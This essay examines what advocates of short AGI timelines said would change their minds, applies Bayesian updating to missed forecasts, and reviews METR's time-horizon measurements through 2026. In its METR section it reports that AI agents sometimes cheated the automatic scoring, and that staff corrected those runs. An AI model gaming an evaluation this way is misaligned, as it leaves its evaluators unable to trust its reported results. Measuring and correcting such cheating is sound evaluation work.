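# What advocates of short AGI timelines said in advance would change their minds

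## Who expects AGI soon, and what counts as a condition for giving that up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines". A short timeline puts much of its probability on AGI arriving within about five years of the forecast. Since 2024, several prominent researchers and some leaders of AI companies have published such forecasts, and a few of them have also said what evidence would change their minds. Without such a statement, a forecaster whose date passes can name a later one, and outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence justified the change.

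### From scaling to a date

Most short timelines rest on the scaling hypothesis. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is its best-known statement. It was prompted by OpenAI's 2020 release of GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than its predecessor. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that can be scaled up, they need only train larger neural networks on more data with more computing power, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it eventually becomes the easiest way to do well in training. A network that learns to predict text picks up letter frequencies first, then words, then grammar, and only something like reasoning can remove the errors that remain.

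Part of this is a measured regularity. A model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text it has not seen, falls as a power law of the computation that goes into training. Gwern used the fitted formula

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training computation in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 units give a loss of about 1.73, and a thousand times more computation would bring it down to about 1.24. What new abilities would come with a drop of that size? Gwern's answer was "I don't know."

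In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that the scaling hypothesis makes a falsifiable claim about loss, since the curve either keeps falling or flattens. They object that its claim about abilities is unfalsifiable because its proponents don't commit themselves to which abilities will appear or when. So a forecaster can't get a date for AGI from the hypothesis alone and has to add a schedule for those abilities.

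Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, bases his forecast on counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases, in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. He estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an OOM a year. He also estimates that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 brought 4.5 to 6 OOMs and took models from roughly a preschooler's ability to a smart high-schooler's. He expects about 5 more OOMs, with a range of 3 to 6, in the four years to the end of 2027. He adds gains from "unhobbling", which means giving a chatbot tools, time to think and the ability to work on its own. He concludes that a second jump of the same size would take models from a smart high-schooler's ability to somewhere around an expert's.

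That last step is an induction, and sceptics question it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi asks why success on tasks that resemble the training data should imply success on new ones. Abram, who takes the other side in that debate, replied that AI companies had already changed their methods twice (chat training in 2022, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in 2024), and that AI only has to become good at AI research for the rest to follow. A slowdown should therefore worry someone who trusts the trend, but even if the trend continued for years, someone with Tsvi's doubts could still want to know whether the abilities carry over to unfamiliar work.

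### The forecasters

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, after working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and founding an investment firm focused on AGI. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and later wrote that the field was "on course" for it. He attached no probability to either phrase. Axios reported at the time, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, that his was a minority view within the industry and that, as an investor, he had a stake in the matter.

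*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, founded the AI Futures Project to write it. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

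Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and his company have expressed the same forecast with at least three levels of confidence, which Ryan Greenblatt compared in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House science office said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company's blog post about that submission used the phrase "we expect" and gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt took the forecast to mean a probability of about 50%, but granted that some of the wording fits a probability closer to 25%.

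In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a longer timeline than the others. In late 2025, he gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He thought AI at least that capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He also described several ways 2026 might turn out and what he would conclude from each.

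### What they mean by AGI

These forecasts have different endpoints. Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do his or his friends' jobs, especially the work of an AI researcher or engineer, though he says robotics may take longer. Amodei's powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate dates for a series of stages, from the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, to superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Altman has nearly abandoned the term. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), he called AGI "hugely overloaded" and said he would rather aim for an automated researcher than satisfy everyone with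 a definition.

Even Amodei's description, the fullest of these, had to be made more specific before anyone could check it. Greenblatt translated it into the ability to fully or almost fully automate three kinds of work: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He wrote that the forecast has clearly failed if AI systems obviously have none of these abilities by the start of July 2027.

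The choice of milestone can change a forecast date by years. In April 2025 Lifland had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder and added one year to reach AGI. In the AI 2027 scenario, about six months separate the superhuman coder from something like Amodei's powerful AI. Greenblatt thinks the gap between full automation of engineering and powerful AI could be one to four years. OpenAI's intern is a less demanding milestone than any of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had reached that goal, defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting that goal is good evidence about the pace of progress, but Amodei's forecast could still fail.

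### Median, mode and scenario

Forecasters who acknowledge their uncertainty spread probability over many years, and they can summarize that distribution as a single date in more than one way. The median is the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and the mode is the year they consider most likely. The two differ when the distribution has a long tail, as it nearly always does for AGI timelines.

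Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over the following decades. Her mode, or most likely year, is 2027, and her median is the end of 2029. She also thinks there is about a 74% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, so if that happens, it will be roughly what she expected, even though AGI didn't arrive in her most likely year.

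Kokotajlo was in a similar but milder position. His median was 2027 when the team began drafting, and Lifland confirms in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline came from that median. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode and also, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because "it would be annoying to change".

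A scenario differs from either number because it follows one path in detail, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland described the aim as the most plausible story possible at that level of detail. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning faster than most of what the team thought might happen. Events can therefore run somewhat behind the scenario without counting against the team's actual forecasts. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

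In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers had compared its old mode with its new median. In Kokotajlo's case, that mistake alone makes his forecast seem to have moved a year further back than it did. Aschenbrenner also distinguished the two when defending his own forecast. He wrote that reasonable people can disagree about the median, but that the modal year should fall late in this decade.

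### What a stated condition is

A stated condition is an observation that a forecaster said in advance would make them lengthen or give up a short timeline. For example, Greenblatt said that if AI was still not seriously speeding up engineers inside AI companies near the end of 2026, he would move to longer timelines and put more weight on powerful AI staying out of reach for some time. His timeline is only borderline short, but his statement fits the definition.

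Much of what people cite as a condition does not commit the speaker to giving up a short timeline. In early 2025, for example, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The prediction has a number and a deadline, so anyone can try to score it, but he did not say what he would conclude about powerful AI if it failed.

OpenAI's dates are goals. Altman wrote of them, "We may totally fail at this goal" (post reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). A company can set a target it expects to miss, so we may learn little from a miss about what its leaders believed. The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, which is partly understandable because he presented them as how the company currently thinks as well as how it plans.

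"The error bars are large," Aschenbrenner writes in his essay, and he lists ways he could be wrong: data could run out, unhobbling could stop at expert chatbots, or the long trendlines could break. These are real possibilities, and he deserves credit for naming them, but in that passage he does not say how flat a trendline must be, or for how long, before he would call it broken.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can perform at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. As a pure gamble, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning. But the money goes to charity, so the stakes are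 a looser guide to what he believes. Unlike most forecasts, the bet has judges and a deadline, but it doesn't commit either man to changing his timeline.

A stated condition is specific if it names a measure, a threshold on that measure, a date for the reading, and the size of the change in forecast that would follow. Greenblatt came closest to supplying all four when he described what would *shorten* his timeline. If, in June 2026, AI was speeding up research engineers by about 3x and usually completing tasks several weeks long inside AI companies, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15% and put his median at the start of 2031.

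He was vaguer about how far he would move toward later timelines. He would shift to "slightly later timelines" and cut his chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 by "a decent amount" if, by the end of 2026, engineers were working 1.75 times as fast and AI was typically completing tasks of nearly a day, which was about what he expected. He gave a measure, a threshold and a date, but described the size of the change so loosely that he could later move by three months or by three years and claim to have kept to it.

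Greenblatt objects to using the share of code that AI writes as a measure because it has no clear relation to useful output. He guesses that AI was already writing most of the code Anthropic's staff committed when they reported speed-ups of only 20 to 40%. He prefers to measure how much AI speeds up engineers inside AI companies, but concedes that this is hard to judge and that outsiders see little of it.

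### Lengthening a timeline and abandoning it

A forecaster lengthens her timeline when she moves probability to later years. If her median goes from 2028 to 2030, she may still hold a short timeline. She abandons a short timeline when she stops believing that AGI is likely within a few years, usually because she no longer trusts her reason for expecting it. One disappointing year can easily justify lengthening a timeline but is seldom enough to justify abandoning a short one.

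If 2026 went as Greenblatt expected, he would push his near-term dates back a little, but he would also grow more confident that current methods will produce powerful AI within 15 years, and probably within ten, since they would have kept improving fairly quickly. Aschenbrenner's essay comes much closer to giving a condition for abandoning the expectation of AGI soon. He wrote that if the present scale-up does not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI "might be a long way out", because spending and computing power cannot keep growing at this rate.

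Forecasters can also admit that a prediction was wrong without changing their timelines much. Greenblatt asks Anthropic to do this if early 2027 passes without powerful AI. He does not think a failed 50% forecast should change anyone's view much by itself, and he accepts that a forecaster who gets an intermediate prediction wrong may still have good reasons, from other evidence, to keep a short timeline. He still wants Anthropic to acknowledge the error publicly and make new predictions that others can check.

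## How far a failed sign should move a forecast

A forecaster who sees the bad sign she named, such as a year without progress, has to decide how much to lower her probability of a short timeline. She can calculate this if she has estimated how likely the sign was under a short timeline and how likely it was otherwise.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. Bayes' rule, in a form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), is

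new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of the observation if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose Ana gives a short timeline a 50% chance and says a stall in AI progress would change her mind. She thinks a stall is 10% likely if the short timeline is right and 50% likely if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2. A stall would lower her odds from 1 to 0.2, a probability of about 17%. Ben also starts at 50%, but he expects uneven progress toward AGI and thinks a stall is 40% likely if the short timeline is right and 50% likely if it is wrong. His likelihood ratio is 0.8, so the same stall would lower his probability to about 44%.

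Ana and Ben could both sincerely say that a stall would lengthen their timelines, but only Ana's statement commits her to much. Such a statement is a strong commitment only if the short-timeline view makes the failed sign unlikely, and clearly less likely than it would be if that view were wrong. Someone with Tsvi's doubts might think the usual measures of progress will probably keep rising for years whether or not AGI is near. If a stall is 10% likely on the short-timeline view and 15% likely otherwise, seeing one should lower a 50% forecast only to 40%.

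The forecast after a failed sign also depends on the prior. With Ana's likelihoods, a forecaster who started at 90% would still be at 64% after the stall, so keeping a short timeline doesn't prove that the forecaster ignored the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on how strongly it predicts the data, for instance when they know how often such data occur if the hypothesis is true. Nobody has such frequencies for AGI, so the forecaster has to estimate the likelihoods herself, and her estimates are more useful if she publishes them before the result is in.

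In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that he wanted Anthropic to make predictions for 2026 that the company expected to come true and he did not, because he was looking for a large likelihood ratio. The only such prediction he knew of for early 2026 was Amodei's about code, so he worked out himself what the company ought to expect.

### Evidence has to count both ways

Whoever would lengthen a timeline on a stall must shorten it on continued growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before an observation, the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the probability she holds now:

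P(claim) = P(claim if stall) × P(stall) + P(claim if no stall) × P(no stall)

Ana's overall chance of a stall is 30%, halfway between her 10% and her 50%. If there is no stall, her forecast rises to about 64%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, 17% after a stall and 64% without one average to her original 50% (0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 64%). Ben's forecast rises only to about 55% without a stall. Because a stall would lower his forecast only slightly, growth can't raise it much, and he can't treat each impressive new model as strong confirmation.

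Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Spee described trials in which a bad life proved the accused guilty and so did a good one, because witches supposedly tried to appear virtuous. A forecaster would reason the same way if she took fast progress as a sign that AGI was near and slow progress as a sign that the companies were hiding their best models. Either inference can sound reasonable on its own, so it helps to write down both before the result is known.

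A forecaster who is nearly sure that growth will continue should raise her probability of short timelines only slightly if it does, but lower that probability a lot if it doesn't.

Anyone can also use the rule to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Greenblatt's forecast for powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to perhaps 15% if progress up to June 2026 was very fast. If he thought such progress had a 10% chance, his forecast would have to average 5% across the other 90% of cases. Three-quarters of his original 6% would then come from futures where progress up to June 2026 had looked fairly ordinary. That is odd, because he also argued that powerful AI by early 2027 would need a massive speed-up relatively soon. He offered the 15% as a rough guess, so I wouldn't hold him to it, but the example illustrates how hard it is to give consistent conditional forecasts.

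A sound forecaster's probability can drift steadily in one direction, as Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Her current probability only has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who gives a president a 60% chance of re-election might go to 63% on good news and 54% on bad news, and these balance if the good news is twice as likely. She should then expect to move up most of the time. Greenblatt's plan to lengthen his timeline slightly if 2026 went as he expected is coherent for the same reason, because he would have shortened it a great deal in the less likely case of very fast progress. A median that slips later year after year is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. Lewis accepts that updating too slowly can produce the same pattern, but thinks it takes a record across many questions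 to distinguish that from sound updating.

### When a date passes

Amodei gave a forecast with two dates in February 2026, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years, and he put 90% on its arriving within ten. (His reasons come up later, with the other company leaders' dates.) Suppose three years pass without it. He has used up the 50 points of probability that lay before early 2029, and 40 of the remaining 50 lie between then and year ten. If he has learned nothing else in the meantime, his chance of success by year ten is

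(0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

So his forecast sounded like a bet on the next three years, but if they passed without success, he would still be 80% confident of success by early 2036. At another point in the interview he put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%". The same miss would lower 95% to 90%, and 99% only to 98%.

His median would move much further. If he had spread the 40 points evenly over the last seven years, his new median would be mid-2033, more than four years after the old one. To judge whether he has taken a missed date seriously, readers therefore need his new median as well as his ten-year figure.

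His numbers also fit a constant chance of success. If the chance in any three-year stretch is always 50%, provided success hasn't happened yet, then the chance within ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/3), which is also 90%. A forecaster who assumed this could repeat the same two figures in 2029 and again in 2032 without contradicting himself. Lewis calls this a constant hazard, and it suits events that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state. It suits AGI less well if people expect it because a steady trend is about to reach it. In that case, the probability should be concentrated around the expected date, and a miss should raise doubts about the trend or about where it leads.

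A miss should lower our trust in a forecaster. Suppose he gives each of several events a 50% chance, and we think he is equally likely to be well calibrated, with half of such events happening, or badly overconfident, with only a fifth happening. One miss lowers the chance that he is well calibrated from 50% to 38%, and four misses on unrelated questions would lower it to 13%. Four missed dates for AGI would lower it less than four unrelated misses, because a single mistake about AGI could have caused all of them.

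A run of successes can mislead us too. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance. The crowd gives each of them 90%, and one forecaster gives each 99%. When nine happen, the forecaster appears to have beaten the crowd nine times out of ten. Yet his Brier score, a standard measure of error in which lower is better, is 0.196, while the crowd's is 0.180.

### Trends, deadlines and pace

The conditions that forecasters name for AGI work in three different ways.

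If someone expects AGI soon because a curve has been rising steadily, and the curve goes flat, progress has been delayed and she has also lost the reason for her forecast, so she may have grounds to abandon the short timeline altogether. But it is hard to tell a break in the trend from a pause. AI companies release models in steps, so three flat months are likely whether or not the trend continues, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Eighteen flat months would be much harder to reconcile with a short timeline. A condition that mentions a stall without saying how long it must last therefore omits most of what determines how far the stall should move a forecast.

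After a missed deadline, the forecaster removes the probability that lay before the date and scales up the rest, as in Amodei's case. The more probability there was before the date, the more the forecast changes. Greenblatt had only 6% on powerful AI by early 2027, so its failure to arrive would hardly affect his forecast. A missed deadline should change a forecast more when the forecaster also gave a reason to think AGI is less likely to arrive in the years that follow. Aschenbrenner gave such a reason when he pointed to the limits on spending and computing power. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time growth in both slows, he can't simply move the lost probability to the next few years.

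If progress is slower than a scenario assumes, the remaining time gets longer. For example, a milestone that the scenario puts 24 months away moves to 32 months if real progress runs at three-quarters of the scenario's speed. Greenblatt used the same method in the other direction to work out what Anthropic's forecast required. He shortened the rest of the AI 2027 timeline to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. He expected real progress to be three or four times slower than in this shortened timeline, at least for the next year or so.

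Measuring the pace of progress against a forecast is useful because it gives a number long before the deadline. But it rarely gives anyone a reason to abandon the forecast, since progress at any speed above zero eventually reaches the predicted outcome. Stretching the whole timeline by one factor also assumes that the later stages will slow down in the same proportion as the early ones. In AI 2027, the later stages depend on AI speeding up its own development, which could start late and still go quickly, or never happen.

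### Blaming another assumption

Even when a sign clearly fails, the forecaster can choose which belief to give up. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in the early twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. A theory yields a prediction only when scientists combine it with other assumptions, such as assumptions about their instruments or about what else is present. If the prediction fails, they know that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

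Astronomers faced this choice twice with Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier also proposed a new planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. The theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

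Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens's *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) to divide the blame. In the simplest case, the failure rules out only the possibility that the theory and the extra assumption are both true. Let P be the probability of the theory beforehand, and let A be the probability of the assumption if the theory is true. Then

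new probability of the theory = P × (1 − A) ÷ (1 − A × P)

If a theory starts at 50% probability and the assumption used to test it starts at 90%, a failed prediction lowers the theory to 9%. If both start at 50%, the theory falls only to 33%. If the theory starts at 90% and the assumption at 50%, the theory falls only to 82%, while the assumption's probability falls much further. Gershman concludes that people who keep a well-supported belief after a failed prediction may be reasoning correctly.

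The same idea explains the difference between Ana and Ben. Ana gave a 10% chance of a stall on the short timeline, to allow for things like a chip shortage or a misleading benchmark. Ben gave 40%. If Ana says 10% in advance but, after a stall, reasons as though the chance had always been 40%, she ends up with a 44% probability for the short timeline instead of 17%. She has protected her forecast by changing an assumption after the event, and nobody can tell unless she wrote down the 10%.

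Some changes of this kind are legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably protect the "hard core" of a research programme by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a programme progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they don't. The Neptune case passes this test because astronomers could use the repaired theory to work out where to look. A forecaster who blames a stall on a shortage of chips can pass it too, if she predicts how much progress will follow once the chips arrive, and by when.

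Lakatos set no time limit, however, and he thought a degenerating programme could recover. Copernicus's astronomy implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth moves, but nobody detected the shift for almost three centuries. Someone who forecasts AGI within five years can't reasonably ask for that much patience, so she needs to limit her excuses in advance.

Patel pressed Amodei on an excuse of this sort, complaining that when a model can't do something, people blame "diffusion", the time businesses take to adopt a technology. Amodei replied that the delay is real, and he put a rough limit on it. He said that once powerful AI exists, trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to follow, or conceivably five, though he doubted it would be that long.

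## Length of task that AI agents can complete

If AI agents do poorly on a test that researchers run themselves, advocates of short timelines can't blame slow adoption by businesses. The best-known test of this kind comes from Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt each said what results on such a scale would make them expect AGI later.

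### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the time horizon.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks from the same instructions the AI agents get. They earn extra for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the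 times of successful attempts, so if three people take one, two and four hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

Next, METR connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and work in steps, and runs it six times on every task. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the automatic scoring, and correct those scores. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

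chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a k of about 0.8. At that value, GPT-5 has roughly an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

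A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

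METR plots the length of task each AI model can complete against the model's release date. As of March 2025, the longest task length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

### Two conditions named in 2025

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo asked a sceptic in the comments for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked before 2027. He suggested using METR's measure, and asked whether the best available version of it a year later would show a plateau or at least a fourfold gain over the model leading at the time of the exchange. The sceptic expected less than a fourfold gain, and was more confident that there would not be a sixteenfold gain in two years. Kokotajlo then agreed that his timelines would lengthen significantly if coding horizons failed to keep up with METR's trend. The sceptic said that continued growth would make him very worried that AGI was near.

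Kokotajlo named a measure, a threshold and a date, which is more specific than most exchanges about AGI, though "significantly" could mean one year or ten. His two tests also differ slightly. Fourfold growth in a year means doubling every six months, whereas METR's seven-month doubling trend gives about 3.3-fold growth. Growth of 3.5-fold would have exceeded the trend but fallen short of fourfold.

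In early 2025, Greenblatt said he would lengthen his timeline if AI did not succeed at 70% of a more realistic set of tasks within three to five years. Each task would take a good software engineer eight hours without much prior context, and the set would be sampled to resemble engineers' actual work as closely as possible. He expected AI to reach 70% in that period if timelines were short.

He also gave a rough rule: if AI was well short of the target and the trend implied N years until it reached 64-hour tasks, his median for AGI would become about 3N years away. For example, if the realistic horizon is two hours and doubles every seven months, reaching 64 hours takes five doublings, or 2.9 years, so his median would be nearly nine years away. At the time, he thought the realistic horizon might be only about 30 minutes but was doubling every four months. Reaching 64 hours would then take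 seven doublings, or 2.3 years, and three times that is seven years, which was his actual median.

The factor of three is a judgement for which he gave no derivation. But it means he had already allowed for considerable difficulty in getting from long benchmark tasks to AGI. He also specified how much he would change his mind, which most stated conditions leave out.

### What METR measured

Emptysqua.re reported METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tdo for the middle of 2025, Aigazine for Claude Opus 4.5, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* for the first half of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relied on The Information for the newest figure.

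| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | April 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
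| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | about a work week |

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its test, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. Using this version, it estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

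The margins of error are very wide. For Opus 4.5, the confidence interval ran from just under two hours to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or over three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. One such result is therefore not enough to tell whether progress stalled for a year or stayed on trend.

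Cotra, who works at METR, blames the shortage of hard tasks. The collection has few very long tasks, and the times humans need to complete them are more often guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded version 1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of its tasks. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, a plateau on the chart might have meant only that the test was too easy.

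In November 2026, METR published new results from an extended test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after the January release, had predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

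In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

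Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always raise its difficulty for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model's time horizon can grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This might exaggerate the growth of earlier years, but it can't explain the growth in the table, because every 50% horizon there is above half an hour, where difficulty rises fairly steadily.

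### Kokotajlo's condition a year later

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart less than 11 months after *AI 2027* was published. The model's 12-hour time horizon was about 14 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model on the chart when the scenario appeared. Even the lower end of its confidence interval was more than six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Compared with o3, which METR added two weeks after the scenario came out, the gain was nearly eightfold, with a lower bound of 3.5-fold. The change of version makes these comparisons slightly less reliable, but a factor of 14 leaves a wide margin for error.

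So the condition was not met, and the sixteenfold gain the sceptic described also came early. Assuming a 40-hour work week, the horizon grew about 48-fold in some 20 months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra.

Growth this fast helped shorten Kokotajlo's timeline, as it should have, since a failure to keep up would have lengthened it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier, partly because of METR's new data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They called the trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

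However, METR's trend was easier to keep up with than *AI 2027*. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had only just reached an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve put that horizon at four hours by the end of the year. AI progress could have fallen well behind Kokotajlo's scenario without meeting the condition he had given the sceptic.

Greenblatt made a similar comparison that month in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell far short of that, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress had been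 somewhat faster than usual but without any very large jump.

### Whether longer horizons carry over to real work

Another sceptic in the *AI 2027* comments told Kokotajlo that METR's trend was not a crux for him. The sceptic could easily imagine a model beating the eight-hour tests within 21 months. But he did not think anyone would be able to give that model an engineer's job, with the information on the engineer's computer, and reliably get a day's work from it. He expected real-world horizons to grow too, but more slowly than those on the benchmark, so that the gap would keep widening.

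Someone with this view also predicted rapid growth on METR's chart, so two years of it are almost no evidence about AGI to them. They need a measure of the gap instead.

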